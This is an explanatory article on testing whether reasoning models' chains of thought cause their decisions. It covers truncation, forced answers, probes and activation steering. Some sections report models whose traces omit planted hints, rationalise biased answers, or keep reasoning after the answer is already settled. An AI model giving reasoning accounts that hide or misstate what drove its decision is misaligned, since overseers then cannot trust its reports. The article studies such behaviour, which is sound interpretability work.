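# Does visible reasoning cause a model's decision? Resistance to steering, padded reasoning and how to test for them

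## What it means for written reasoning to cause a decision

Reasoning models are language models that write a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. The trace reads like someone working through a problem, and many people use it as an explanation of what the model did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that about 22% relied on the trace as an account of a model's internal computation, for instance to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe. But reading the trace, however closely, does not show whether it played any part in producing what the model then did.

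*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a user asks Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, to play the song "Baby Shark". The model's only tool is set_volume, a function that adjusts the playback volume. The model writes a paragraph noting that the user wants a song, that the function cannot play audio, and that it should tell the user so, and then it declines the request.

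The decision here is the refusal, though in other cases it could be the option chosen in a quiz or a tool call. The paragraph would look the same whether it caused the refusal or the model was going to decline anyway. To find out which, one has to know what the model does with the same request when the paragraph is missing or different. If it declines just as often, the paragraph made no difference, however sensible it was.

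### How the text feeds back into the model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in the whole sequence so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, appends it and starts again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S₀ = the user's input, and Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

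where M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The decision comes out of the same loop, so by the time the model reaches it, every token of the trace is part of the input. Order matters for this reason. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts models that reason and then act with models that act and then explain: reasoning written beforehand lies on the causal path to the decision, and an explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced it. But a place on the path only gives the text an opportunity. The model may compute the decision almost entirely from the prompt and pass over the words in between.

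Within each round, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers and updates that list at each of its layers. These numbers, called activations, hold what the model has computed at each token and layer. Researchers with access to the model can read or change them.

To train a probe, Esakkiraja and colleagues collected the model's activations on many requests and labelled each request by whether the model ended up calling a tool. The probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. It gave the "Baby Shark" request a 0.16 probability of a tool call, consistent with the refusal that followed. A good probe shows that information about the decision is present at that point in the computation, but not that the model uses it.

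A steering vector changes the activations. The simplest way to compute one is to average the activations over requests where the model called a tool, μ₊, and over requests where it did not, μ₋, then take the difference: v = μ₊ − μ₋. During generation, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a steering vector to get the same model to answer the song request by setting the volume to 100.

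### Influence as a difference between two distributions

The model samples its tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to different traces and different decisions. At any point in a trace, the model has a probability distribution over possible decisions, such as declining or calling the tool. A piece of the trace has causal influence to the extent that removing it changes this distribution.

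Researchers estimate the two distributions by resampling. They cut the trace at a chosen point, keep the part before the cut (the prefix), and have the model write the rest many times. Suppose one sentence in the song trace reads "there is no function for playing audio" and, to use invented numbers, the model declines in 90 of 100 continuations when the prefix includes that sentence. When the prefix ends just before it and a different sentence takes its place, the model declines in 70 of 100. The sentence raised the probability of declining from 0.70 to 0.90, an influence of 0.20. With 100 samples on each side, the 95% margin of error for this estimate is about 0.11 either way, so the effect is real but its size is only roughly known.

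When there are more than two possible decisions, a single subtraction can't capture the whole change. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical. In the song example it is about 0.15. Other studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which an intervention changes the decision. A flip rate is easy to understand, but it misses shifts in probability that don't change the decision. For example, if a sentence raises the probability of declining from 0.70 to 0.90, declining is still the most likely decision.

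By the same definition, padding is reasoning tokens whose removal leaves the probabilities of the possible decisions unchanged, within measurement error. If the model declines in 90 of 100 samples with a sentence and 91 of 100 without it, the true difference could still be some eight or nine percentage points, so calling the sentence padding can mean only that its effect is no larger than that.

Repetition makes padding harder to identify. In the real song trace, the model makes the same point about the missing playback function several times. If any one of those statements is removed, the others may still lead to the same decision, so each could look like padding when tested alone, even though removing them all might change the decision. It is safer to call a whole stretch of text padding after removing all of it than after testing each sentence separately.

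### Influence is not honest reporting

People who ask whether a trace is "real" reasoning often confuse whether the text influenced the decision with whether it accurately reports how the decision was made. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful trace must influence the decision, identify every factor that was critical to it, and correctly describe how those factors led to it.

Levy and colleagues explain how a model can depend on its written reasoning even when the text doesn't fully or clearly show how it reached its answer. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You could not finish without the board, because nothing else carries your work forward. Yet you might do several sums in your head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that a visitor would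 misread. Reasoning tokens serve the same purpose as the board, carrying the state of a computation from one round to the next.

Tokens can be necessary for a result without describing how a program reached it, and the program may not use them in the sense we read them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it, so it needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list doesn't explain how it computed them. A second program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. It would work just as well, though its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The example shows only what is possible. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human language pushes models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, and it seems quite likely that it does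 to some degree.

Macar and colleagues give an example of text that is causal but misleading. They showed a reasoning model multiple-choice questions along with a hint favouring a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint from the prompt, pasted in the opening sentences of that trace and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The text therefore influenced the answer, but someone reading it would not learn about the hint. Part of the effect may come from what the model leaves out, since the word "Wait", which often precedes a second look, appeared 30% less often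 across their traces when the hint was present.

Models also produce misleading traces when no hint has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and in the printed trace it reasons correctly from hemispheres. When the two places were swapped, it still answered No in 126 of 200 runs, and in the printed trace it argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share with a systematic contradiction ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, both now old models. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards Yes or No and then argues for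 that answer, which would make its reasoning a rationalisation of a decision already made on other grounds. They concede that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case the written reasoning would still lead to the answer, but from bad facts.

A trace can also mislead just by leaving things out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases on ordinary prompts where the trace states no false cause, but nobody could have predicted the model's action from reading it.

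Written reasoning can also be accurate without affecting the decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that very short prefixes already set the decision to refuse or comply, and that later thinking rarely changes it. It adds that an early decision is not a fault in itself, since some prompts are clear enough to settle at once. The paragraph of reasoning in the "Baby Shark" refusal may well be accurate but have no effect. Testing its accuracy and its effect would take two separate experiments. The first is to add a working playback tool to the prompt. If the refusal disappears, the missing tool was the reason for it, and the paragraph reported that reason correctly. The second is to restore the original prompt and remove the paragraph. If the model still refuses, the paragraph did not cause the refusal.

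### Hints that act through the text without appearing in it

Much of the evidence against traces comes from one test. The experimenter plants a hint, keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models with three sets of questions and three styles of hint. In every combination, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. They argue that these omissions do not prove the text had no effect on the answer, because a trace compresses a large, spread-out computation into a few sentences and will leave things out.

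To measure that hand, they split the effect of a hint in two. Let *c* be the trace the model writes without the hint and *c*ₕ the trace it writes with the hint, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a trace. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, *c*) − *p*(plain prompt, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, *c*ₕ) − *p*(plain prompt, *c*).

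In a made-up example, a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when neither the prompt nor the trace is changed, 0.25 when only the prompt contains the hint, and 0.40 when only the trace comes from the hinted run. The direct effect of the hint is then 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so most of its influence passes through the written reasoning.

For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, although the traces did not name the hint. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4b on two of the sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata and gave the answer away, the direct effect generally dominated. However, for Qwen-3-32B in thinking mode, the only reasoning model tested, the indirect effect of the metadata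 hint was negative, meaning the trace written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also drew many traces per question. With 16 draws, Gemma's chance of producing at least one trace that named the professor rose to nearly 90%, which they took as a sign that the single traces were incomplete rather than false. For the subtler hints, extra draws barely raised the small models' chance of naming the hint. The language model they used to decide whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some "silent" traces may have named it. When they repeated two of their other tests on traces with no hint words, the findings held.

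Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable rate of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Both sides can be right because they care about different things. A trace's omission of a hint is weak evidence either way about whether the reasoning caused the decision. But for an auditor who needs to know that a professor's opinion changed the answer, that omission is itself the failure, even if one of fifteen other traces would have mentioned the opinion.

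### Extra computation, whatever the words

Every additional token also gives the model another round of computation, so a trace could help even if its words were irrelevant. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested this by placing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On sums of two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points. Brauer and colleagues then copied the stored activations at the dot positions from one question's run into another's. On the equations, this changed the answer in about 35% of pairs, so the model had been doing computation relevant to the answer at those positions.

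This benefit seems to depend heavily on the task. *Think Fast* (2026) tested counting sequences of up to 1,000 numbers on a range of benchmarks and found no overall effect, though repeating the question once helped some models a little.

It still matters for testing. Dots that raise accuracy are not padding, since removing them changes the probabilities, but they have no meaning. Deleting a trace removes both the words and the extra rounds of computation. One of Zaman and Srivastava's tests replaced the entire trace with a single "...". A changed answer showed that the trace had mattered, but not whether its meaning had. Filler of the same length is a better comparison, but it is imperfect because an odd string may itself make the model perform worse. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones.

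### Three ways to steer

Researchers can try to change a decision by pushing the activations, editing the trace, or instructing the model how to reason. Pushing activations changes the computation inside M. If the decision changes, the direction they pushed along matters to it, but the push may have changed the text and the decision separately, without the text affecting the decision. Editing the trace changes Sₖ partway through the reasoning. This tests the effect of the words most directly, provided the model continues from the new words and does not ignore or correct them. An instruction changes S₀, before the reasoning starts. Like a hint, it can affect the decision through the trace or directly from the prompt.

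## Finding the point where the answer stops changing

The simplest edit to a reasoning trace is to cut it short. If a model gives the same answer after four sentences as after forty, it did not need the other thirty-six to reach that answer. Researchers can cut the trace after each sentence in turn, record the model's answer each time, and look for the sentence after which the answer stops changing.

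*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The model tested was a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant, older than today's reasoning models, and its traces averaged only four sentences. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Answers to logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam depended on the trace more than answers to any other task except algebra, yet reasoning raised their accuracy by only one percentage point.

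Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with the full trace than with no trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without writing out any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that all the models came from a single proprietary family. They are also now several generations old.

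### How to run the test

Current versions of the test differ in detail but follow the same steps:

1. Let the model write its full trace and its answer.
2. Split the trace into *n* sentences.
3. For each *i* from 0 to *n*, keep only the first *i* sentences. At *i* = 0 the model gets the question with no reasoning at all.
4. Append the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the next thing the model writes has to be the answer.
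5. Record the forced answer Aᵢ and, where possible, the probability the model gave it.

The result is a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ. In its measurements on arithmetic problems, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between having the right answer at some prefix and keeping it. A model might give the correct sum after the third sentence, a wrong one after the fifth and the correct one again after the ninth. The paper also excludes any continuation in which the model kept calculating when it should have answered, because otherwise the experimenter would credit the prefix with an answer that the model worked out afterwards.

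A cap on output length can also distort the results by cutting a run off before the model commits to an answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) first capped output at 1,024 tokens, and thinking seemed to make a model less likely to commit to a wrong answer, such as walking to a car wash and leaving the car at home. But 31 of the 35 thinking runs that contained no commitment had hit the cap mid-thought. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared.

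### A worked example

Here is an invented question. A coat costs £50. The shop takes off 20%, then another 10% off the reduced price. The customer has a £2 voucher that expired last week. Does she pay (A) £30, (B) £34, (C) £35 or (D) £36?

The model writes ten sentences and answers D, which is right. When forced to answer with no reasoning, it picks C, as if the two discounts added up to 30%. In the fourth sentence it takes 10% off £40, and the forced answer changes to D. In the eighth it mentions the voucher, and the forced answer changes to B. In the ninth it notes that the voucher has expired, and the forced answer returns to D.

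| Sentences kept | Tokens so far | Forced answer | Confidence | Smoothed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | C | 0.40 | C |
| 1 | 20 | C | 0.42 | C |
| 2 | 50 | C | 0.40 | C |
| 3 | 75 | C | 0.45 | C |
| 4 | 90 | D | 0.88 | C |
| 5 | 130 | D | 0.90 | D |
| 6 | 160 | D | 0.93 | D |
| 7 | 195 | D | 0.93 | D |
| 8 | 240 | B | 0.70 | D |
| 9 | 270 | D | 0.92 | D |
| 10 | 300 | D | 0.95 | D |

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, define the last-switch index t* as the largest *i* for which Aᵢ and Aᵢ₊₁ differ. Here t* is 8, because the answer is B after eight sentences and D after nine. If Tᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of sentence *i*, the number written after the last switch is

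T_after = Tₙ − T_(t*+1) = 300 − 270 = 30.

On this count, only 10% of the trace came after the answer had settled.

Datta and colleagues regard short detours as noise and remove them with a rule they call hold-for-*k*, under which a new answer counts only once it has lasted *k* sentences in a row. With *k* = 2, the rule accepts D at the fifth sentence and never accepts B. The last switch then leads into sentence 5, which leaves 300 − 130 = 170 tokens, or 57% of the trace. The same trace therefore looks busy almost to the end without smoothing, but more than half redundant with it. The rule also removes brief changes of answer whether they reflect random variation or real doubt. The detour to B was a sensible question about the voucher, and if the next sentence had settled it differently, the model would have answered B. Anyone who smooths should therefore read the sentences where the answer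 flipped.

This trace caused the decision, whichever count we use. The model's answer is C without the trace and D with its first four sentences. A long stretch of text after the last change in the answer shows only that the later text was unnecessary.

A cut also removes everything after it, which makes it a poor test of any single sentence. *LIFT* (2025) writes the effect of cutting just before sentence *i* as a drop in log-probability,

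sᵢ = log p(answer | question, whole trace) − log p(answer | question, first *i* − 1 sentences),

and describes it as the combined importance of that sentence and all the later ones. In the coat example, cutting before sentence 5 gives log 0.95 − log 0.88, or about 0.08, so the last six sentences together hardly matter. Now suppose that D still had a probability of 0.25 after sentence 8, when the model favoured B. Cutting before sentence 9 gives log 0.95 − log 0.25, about 1.3. Sentence 9 looks important only because sentence 8 had just raised a doubt.

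### Answers that never change

Datta and colleagues ran the test on four kinds of task, mostly with models from the open-weight Qwen3 family. On Qwen3-4B, averaged over the tasks, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last switch, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The average covers very different cases, as their figures for this model show:

| Task | Answer never changes (raw / smoothed) | Tokens after the last switch (raw / smoothed) |
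|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 555 / 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 148 / 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 647 / 856 |

The figure of 760 seems to come from the smoothed answers, whose four averages have a mean of about 756, compared with about 550 for the raw answers. The figure also seems to exclude traces with no switch, since the formula would count every token of such a trace. For tool selection, that leaves only a dozen or so traces out of 1,000, so the 856 tokens in that row are very weak evidence.

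Numeric answers changed in more than three-quarters of cases, which makes it hard to conclude that these models decide in advance and then explain themselves. Multiple choice looks different partly because a model with four options can start on the right one by luck, which is much less likely when the answer can be any number. If the reasoning then turns that lucky guess into a firm answer, the last-switch index, like a flip rate, records no change. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on multiple choice and 60 on numeric questions.

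Tool selection is the clearest case of an early decision. The model almost always named the same tool with no reasoning as with the full trace, and the other models behaved much the same. But the forced answer began with the opening of a tool call, so the model could choose which tool to use but could not decline. The decision in the "Baby Shark" request was whether to decline, and testing it would require an opening that allows both a tool call and a refusal.

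The pattern also holds on harder questions. On three difficult benchmarks, between 33% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the smoothed answer last changed. But an answer that settles early can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, almost half of the smoothed sequences never changed, and accuracy was 5%.

### The largest jump in confidence

A model's forced answer can stay the same while its confidence moves a great deal. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore track confidence as well. Their step confidence pᵢ is the highest probability the model gives to any first token of an answer after reading *i* sentences. (The paper prints "arg max", which would give a token, but its calculations need the probability.) The gain from each sentence is Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and the commitment boundary is the sentence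 with the largest gain:

i* = arg max Δᵢ, for *i* from 1 to *n*.

In the coat example, sentence 4 raises confidence by 0.43, from 0.45 to 0.88, and no other sentence raises it by more than 0.22. The boundary is therefore at sentence 4, and 210 of the 300 tokens come after it, compared with 30 after the raw last switch and 170 after the smoothed one. The boundary formula alone doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same, since the model could become confident in one option and later switch to another.

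Scalena and colleagues guard against this by sorting the forced answers into stages. They set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence with the full trace, here 0.675. A forced answer below the threshold counts as no guess, while one above it counts as a final guess if it matches the model's eventual answer and as a mid-guess if it doesn't. The detour to B, at 0.70, is a mid-guess. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, nearly every forced answer after the boundary matched the final one.

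They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemma-4-26B typically reached its boundary after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The position depended more on the model family than on the task, although *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) found that difficulty mattered. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest gain from a single sentence in a trace was usually 4.6 times the second largest.

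The traces show signs of real searching before the boundary. In the same set, traces in which the model held and then dropped at least one intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Sentences that open with "wait", "but" or similar words were about as common after the boundary as before it, so "wait" is not a reliable sign that the answer is still open.

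The boundary positions don't show how often a trace matters, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where reasoning had helped. They dropped a trace if the model was already correct with no reasoning, or if its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. This filter was reasonable because they could not locate a jump in confidence where none occurred, but it also removed the cases where the whole trace was most likely to be padding. The samples of Datta and colleagues are a better guide to how often a trace matters because they include answers that never change.

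Another rule removed traces where two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can, because the first token then doesn't identify the answer. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, this rule removed more than half of Gemma's traces.

### Damaging the text on either side of the boundary

As a second test, Scalena and colleagues altered the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. Following the method of Zhao and colleagues, whose True-Thinking Score measures the effect of single steps, they randomly chose a fixed share of the numbers and raised or lowered each by up to 5. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary, altered numbers in the part before it and forced the model to answer. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary.

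| Share of numbers altered | Answer preserved, damage before the boundary | Answer preserved, damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the two conditions are not symmetrical. When the researchers damaged the text after the boundary, the model still had an intact prefix, which was enough on its own to give the original answer. When they damaged the text before the boundary, they also deleted the rest of the trace, so the model had no intact reasoning to use. A matched test would damage the prefix and keep the later text as the model wrote it. The model might well recover in that test, because the later sentences often repeat the key numbers and the answer itself. The experiment supports the claim that the later text is unnecessary when the earlier text is sound, but it can't show that the earlier text would matter just as much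 if the later text were there to correct it.

Removing the later text never changed the model's answer, but altering half the numbers in it changed the answer in 28% of runs (hence the 72% in the bottom row). The model was therefore reading the later text and sometimes following it even though the prefix was intact. It may only have copied a corrupted final line, such as "so the answer is 73" where the original had 70. Even so, a passage that is padding as the model wrote it can still change the decision if its content is altered.

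Lanham and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023 in a companion test, where they inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. On all eight tasks, this changed the answers somewhat more than cutting the reasoning short did. Some of the difference may be chance, since the model wrote new text after each mistake. But false content can also push a model away from an answer it would have reached with no further text.

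### Gradual changes and late gains

A model's answer doesn't always settle in a single jump. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small text grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They cut the reasoning before each move at many points and made the model choose left, right, up or down. They define commitment as the earliest cut after which the preferred move stays the same. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace, within the range that Scalena and colleagues report for the same model. But the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the chance of another change fell gradually, from 13% per cut at the start of the trace to 2% at the end.

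The preference also settled long before the model stated it. In the 753 decisions where Okcu and colleagues could find an explicit commitment in the text, the forced choice had almost always stabilised earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The early text still affected the choice. When they transplanted a reasoning prefix from another decision, the forced move followed the transplanted reasoning, so the grid alone had not fixed the move.

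The answer was present from the start of the trace in tool selection but took half the trace to settle in grid movement. Picking the right tool from a list may be easy enough for the model to do while reading the prompt. Since the results differ even though both tasks are actions by an agent, we shouldn't assume that a result for one kind of action holds for another.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on two benchmarks rose most steeply in the last 40% of the trace. They cut the traces of five open-weight models at every tenth of their length. On one of the benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. They also replaced each partial trace with other text of the same length. Random tokens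 had almost no effect, and reasoning about a different question often lowered accuracy. The model's own tokens in shuffled order recovered a small part of the gain. So most of the benefit came from what the text said about the question.

Accuracy can still rise late in the reasoning when the average boundary is near the middle. Many traces settle early, but others settle near the end, and these account for the late gains. Consistent with this, Scalena and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 80% to as low as 57% when they cut every gpt-oss-20b trace on MATH-500 at a fixed share of its length. An average boundary of 50% therefore doesn't justify ignoring the second half of a particular trace.

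The end of the trace can also make the answer worse. In the GPQA results of Ballon and colleagues, 7–11% of questions were answered correctly with no reasoning but incorrectly with the full trace. Overall accuracy hides these cases because it shows only the net change. Judging whether reasoning caused a decision requires counting both gains and losses, since a trace that leads to a wrong answer is as causal as one that leads to the right answer.

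### A forced answer is an interruption

Nobody interrupts a model like this in normal use. A model that has not settled on an answer might otherwise generate another thousand tokens, so the forced answer shows what it outputs when it cannot continue. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added wording itself pushes the model to commit to an answer.

Ballon and colleagues measured how much interrupting a model's reasoning can affect its answer. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. Given the first 20% of such a trace on GPQA, the second model was correct in 21–34% of cases when it had to answer at once and in 43–68% when it could continue reasoning first. Given the first 80%, it was correct in 16–25% and 26–50% of cases, respectively. Because the second model was reading another model's trace, these figures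 don't apply directly to a model reading its own. But they show that a forced answer can poorly predict the answer that further reasoning would produce.

The formatting of the answer can also distort the result. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B lost accuracy between 90% and 100% of the trace because it often wrote its answer inside a LaTeX box, a typesetting command that appeared in 27% of its traces and biased the forced answer towards option A. Such a drop could be mistaken for a sign that the last few sentences misled the model. The study's general results held up when the wording that stopped the reasoning was changed. In the grid world, the forced move at the last prefix matched the model's actual move in every decision. Both checks are easy and worth repeating. The first involves trying at least one other wording, and the second involves forcing an answer after the complete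 trace and comparing it with the answer the model gave freely.

### Stopping early, and the value of a second look

If the text after the boundary is unnecessary, a system could stop the model there and save the tokens. Finding the boundary by forcing an answer after each sentence takes more compute than it saves, because each sentence needs a separate run. Both teams therefore trained probes to detect the boundary from the model's activations as it writes.

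The probe of Datta and colleagues estimates whether the current forced answer would match the final one. On Qwen3-4B it saved about 500 tokens per query and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. Stopping at random points saved about as many tokens on multiple choice and lost 4.5 points, so the probe helps only modestly there. Larger savings reduce accuracy further. The main text reports a loss of roughly 4% for a saving of 1,000 tokens on numeric questions with a probe trained on all the tasks, but the appendix, which is the safer guide, lists a loss of 19 points at 1,048 tokens.

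Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on sentences from MATH-500 to separate the three stages: no guess, mid-guess and final guess. Reasoning stops once the probe has labelled a set number of sentences in a row as a final guess. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first such label kept 89% of the full accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens. Stopping after five in a row kept 98% and used 26% fewer tokens. The trained probe also worked on other benchmarks, though less consistently. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, while token use fell by only 6%.

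The abstract reports a saving of up to 55% with negligible loss, while the conclusion reports up to 35%. The higher figure comes from Gemma and Qwen3-14B, but the accuracies the paper states are for gpt-oss-20b. The 55% saving is best read as the most favourable case. The probe's training labels also came from the forced answers, so its success isn't independent evidence that forced answers measure commitment correctly.

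The small losses in accuracy that remain affect whether the later reasoning is worth generating. Where stopping early saves 500 tokens per question and loses two percentage points, the full traces use 50,000 extra tokens over 100 questions and give two more correct answers, or 25,000 tokens for each. That is wasteful for a trivia quiz but well worth it to get a drug dose right. Scalena and colleagues make much the same point about medical, legal and safety-critical uses.

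In most traces, re-checking finds no error and the forced answer doesn't change, so the test correctly marks those sentences as unnecessary in that trace. In a few traces, it does find an error. Because there is no way to tell beforehand which checks will find one, a habit of re-checking can be useful even though most individual checks are padding. In the coat example, stopping after the fourth sentence would have given the right answer and saved 210 tokens. Had the voucher still been valid, stopping there would have ended the reasoning before it covered the voucher, and the customer would have paid £2 too much.

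## Reading the decision from activations before the reasoning ends

Forcing an answer interrupts the model's reasoning, and the wording used to force it can push the model towards one option. A probe avoids both problems because it reads activations that the model computes anyway, without interrupting the reasoning. But a probe needs training, so its results depend on its training examples.

### Training a probe and checking it

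In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They had each model answer questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and stored the activations at every token and layer. They labelled each trace with the letter the model finally chose, whether or not it was correct. They trained the probe on traces cut off at random points so that it would learn to predict the letter from any prefix.

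They then tested the probe on 528 questions kept out of training. Holding out whole questions matters because tokens from the same trace share a label and have similar activations. If some of them went into training and others into the test, a probe could score well just by recognising the trace.

The simplest kind of probe looks at one token. If hₜ is the activation at token *t*, it computes

p = softmax(W hₜ + b),

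where training sets W and b, and the softmax function turns four scores into four probabilities that add up to 1. On the held-out questions, averaged over all positions in the trace, this probe matched R1's final letter 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. A probe that pools over many tokens reached 88%. In its simplest form, it computes

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ), z = Σₜ aₜ hₜ, p = softmax(W z + b),

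with the sums running over all tokens so far. Training also sets q, which determines how much weight aₜ each token gets.

The difference is so large because the answer can't be read from the model's activations at every token. In the coat problem from the previous section, the activations where the model takes 10% off £40 may well contain the answer, while those at a comma three sentences later may not. A single-token probe applied at that comma then can't read the answer, but the pooled probe can still give most of its weight to the earlier calculation.

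A more flexible probe might work out the answers itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained a second pooled probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This is a weak control because no probe, however capable, can learn to answer questions from random labels. Forced answers are better evidence because they need no training, and on these two models they gave much the same results as the probe.

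High probe accuracy late in the trace is also little evidence of an early decision, because by then the model has often written out its choice and the pooled probe can detect it from that text. Early accuracy is more informative. For R1 on MMLU, the probe beat chance while the model was still processing the question.

### How far the text lags behind the probe

At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues compared three predictions of the final answer: the probe's, the forced answer, and a reader model's guess. The reader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question and the reasoning so far, and had to predict which letter the model would choose or reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour one. When the probe is right long before the reader model, they call the reasoning performative, meaning that the model appears to be working out an answer it already has.

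On an MMLU question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probability did not change during any of this.

On MMLU as a whole, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, all three began much lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarized this pattern in one score, the reader's slope minus the probe's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe's accuracy climbs from 0.85 to 0.95 over a trace and the reader's from 0.35 to 0.95. If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, and the score is 0.50. For the real accuracies, they fitted curves and averaged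 the difference in slope over steps of 5% of the trace.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score of 0.417 is a difference between two slopes, not a 42-point gap in accuracy. If the reader trailed the probe by 40 points from the first token to the last, the slopes would be equal and the score would be zero, even though the answer would not have been readable from the text at any point. The probe's GPQA scores also come from probes trained on MMLU and applied to GPQA unchanged. Averaged over the trace, these probes matched the final letter 68% of the time for R1 but only 51% for GPT-OSS. The forced answers don't depend on that transfer, and they show the same pattern.

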